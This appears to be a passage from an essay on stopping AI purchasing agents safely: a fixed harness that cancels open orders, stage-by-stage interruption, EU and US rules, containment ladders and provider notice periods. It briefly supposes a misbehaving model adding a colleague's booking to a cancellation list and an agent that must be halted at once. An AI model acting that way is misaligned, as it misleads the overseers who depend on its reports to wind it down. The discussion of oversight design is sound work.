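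Cancelling the resting order is the only one of these jobs that the program can safely finish without asking anybody, and even then it has to leave any stop-loss order in place. The other cancellations would wreck a trip that the company probably still wants to make.

It also depends on a correct list. If the model writes the list, a misbehaving model could add a booking that belongs to a colleague. The harness should fill in the list itself from sellers' replies.

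Someone might also attack the program. Perez recalls malware found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, written to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. A program that can only cancel the furniture maker's bookings is a less attractive target, but a competitor might still want to use it the week before a fair.

The reply is right that a fixed program should do the winding down, rather than the suspect agent. The program can take hours because it doesn't get more dangerous with time, but the agent should be stopped at once. The program works best for preventing new harm and giving a person an accurate list of unfinished commitments, which that person must still handle.

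### What laws and proposals require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a staged stop. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An agent that books a trade-fair stand would normally fall into neither group.

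The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a purchasing agent, a workable definition would be that the agent can make no new commitments and somebody is responsible for every open one. A button that only ends the program wouldn't meet that definition.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running. None of the forty specifies the order in which a stop should proceed, who may restart the system, or what evidence a restart requires. China has a partial rule on records. If the provider of a humanlike chatbot service limits or stops the service over a major security threat, it must store the relevant records. It must also notify users before the service ends.

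The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the United States in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Under the bill, the Secretary should also consider requiring measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Such a move could help the furniture maker's agent keep working, but the preserved data would belong to the developer and might not include a list of users' hotel bookings.

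Perez proposes two further measures that bear on orphaned commitments. One is a plan for interruption, agreed before the system goes into use and binding on every company that must cooperate in the stop. The other is a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for actions dangerous enough to justify one. If the airline had held the ticket request for an hour, the harness could have withdrawn it. But such a delay would slow purchases for everybody, and buying a $640 ticket probably isn't dangerous enough to justify it.

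*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the barrier around a whole market. Large networks of cooperating agents would operate in markets separated from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person would check transactions before they took effect outside. A halt would then leave fewer outside commitments, because unchecked purchases would still be inside the barrier. But small companies use agents largely to avoid approving each purchase, so this would suit large or risky transactions better than hotel bookings.

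Researchers and companies have gone further than lawmakers in describing gradual stops. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, recommend that developers build a range of interventions, from slowing an agent to pausing it, isolating it and finally ending it. These controls should work outside the agent's reasoning. An operator should also be able to redirect an agent without ending its whole task, which would let the furniture maker switch it from booking to handing over. One of their examples, IBM's "containment ladder", begins by limiting how often an agent can use its tools and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. Stock exchanges also use tiers. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

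Bengio and colleagues also make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects where necessary, which may mean the company using the agent, the platform or both. That works for files on a rented machine, but a cloud company can't cancel a hotel booking it doesn't know about. The company using the agent, here the furniture maker, therefore has to be responsible for outside commitments.

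They leave the safe retirement of agents to future research, but list what it should cover, including revoking credentials, ending helper agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving evidence. The list omits open obligations to other companies, which should be near the top, before credentials are revoked.

### How much notice to expect

A staged stop needs notice, and how much a customer gets depends on the reason for the halt. Planned changes are easy to stage because customers can be told in advance. Anthropic has promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is ample time to finish a trade-fair booking.

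Suspensions can come with less warning. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms required the company to give 30 days' notice to end a contract without cause. It could suspend service much faster over a security risk, a breach of its rules or a legal prohibition, and promised only reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing. A furniture maker should check its own current contract, but it would be unwise to count on any minimum notice before a suspension. Providers have good reason to keep this freedom, since advance notice would give a customer who is misusing a model time to do more harm.

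Even a very short warning can be useful if a program can read it. Amazon's cloud business rents out spare machines cheaply but can take them back, normally with two minutes' warning. Software on the machine can check for the warning and save its work. Two minutes would be enough for the furniture maker's harness to block purchases, cancel the resting order and send its list to an employee.

Model providers could do something similar by adding a shutdown time to each reply. The web already has a standard way to do this, the Sunset header, which says when a service is expected to become unavailable. When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, more than four and a half hours passed before Willison lost access, so the provider could have sent an automatic warning unless the order forbade it. Until providers send such warnings, the harness has to treat the first refused request as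 notice of the shutdown. By then the model is unavailable, so only a program that works without it can begin the staged stop.
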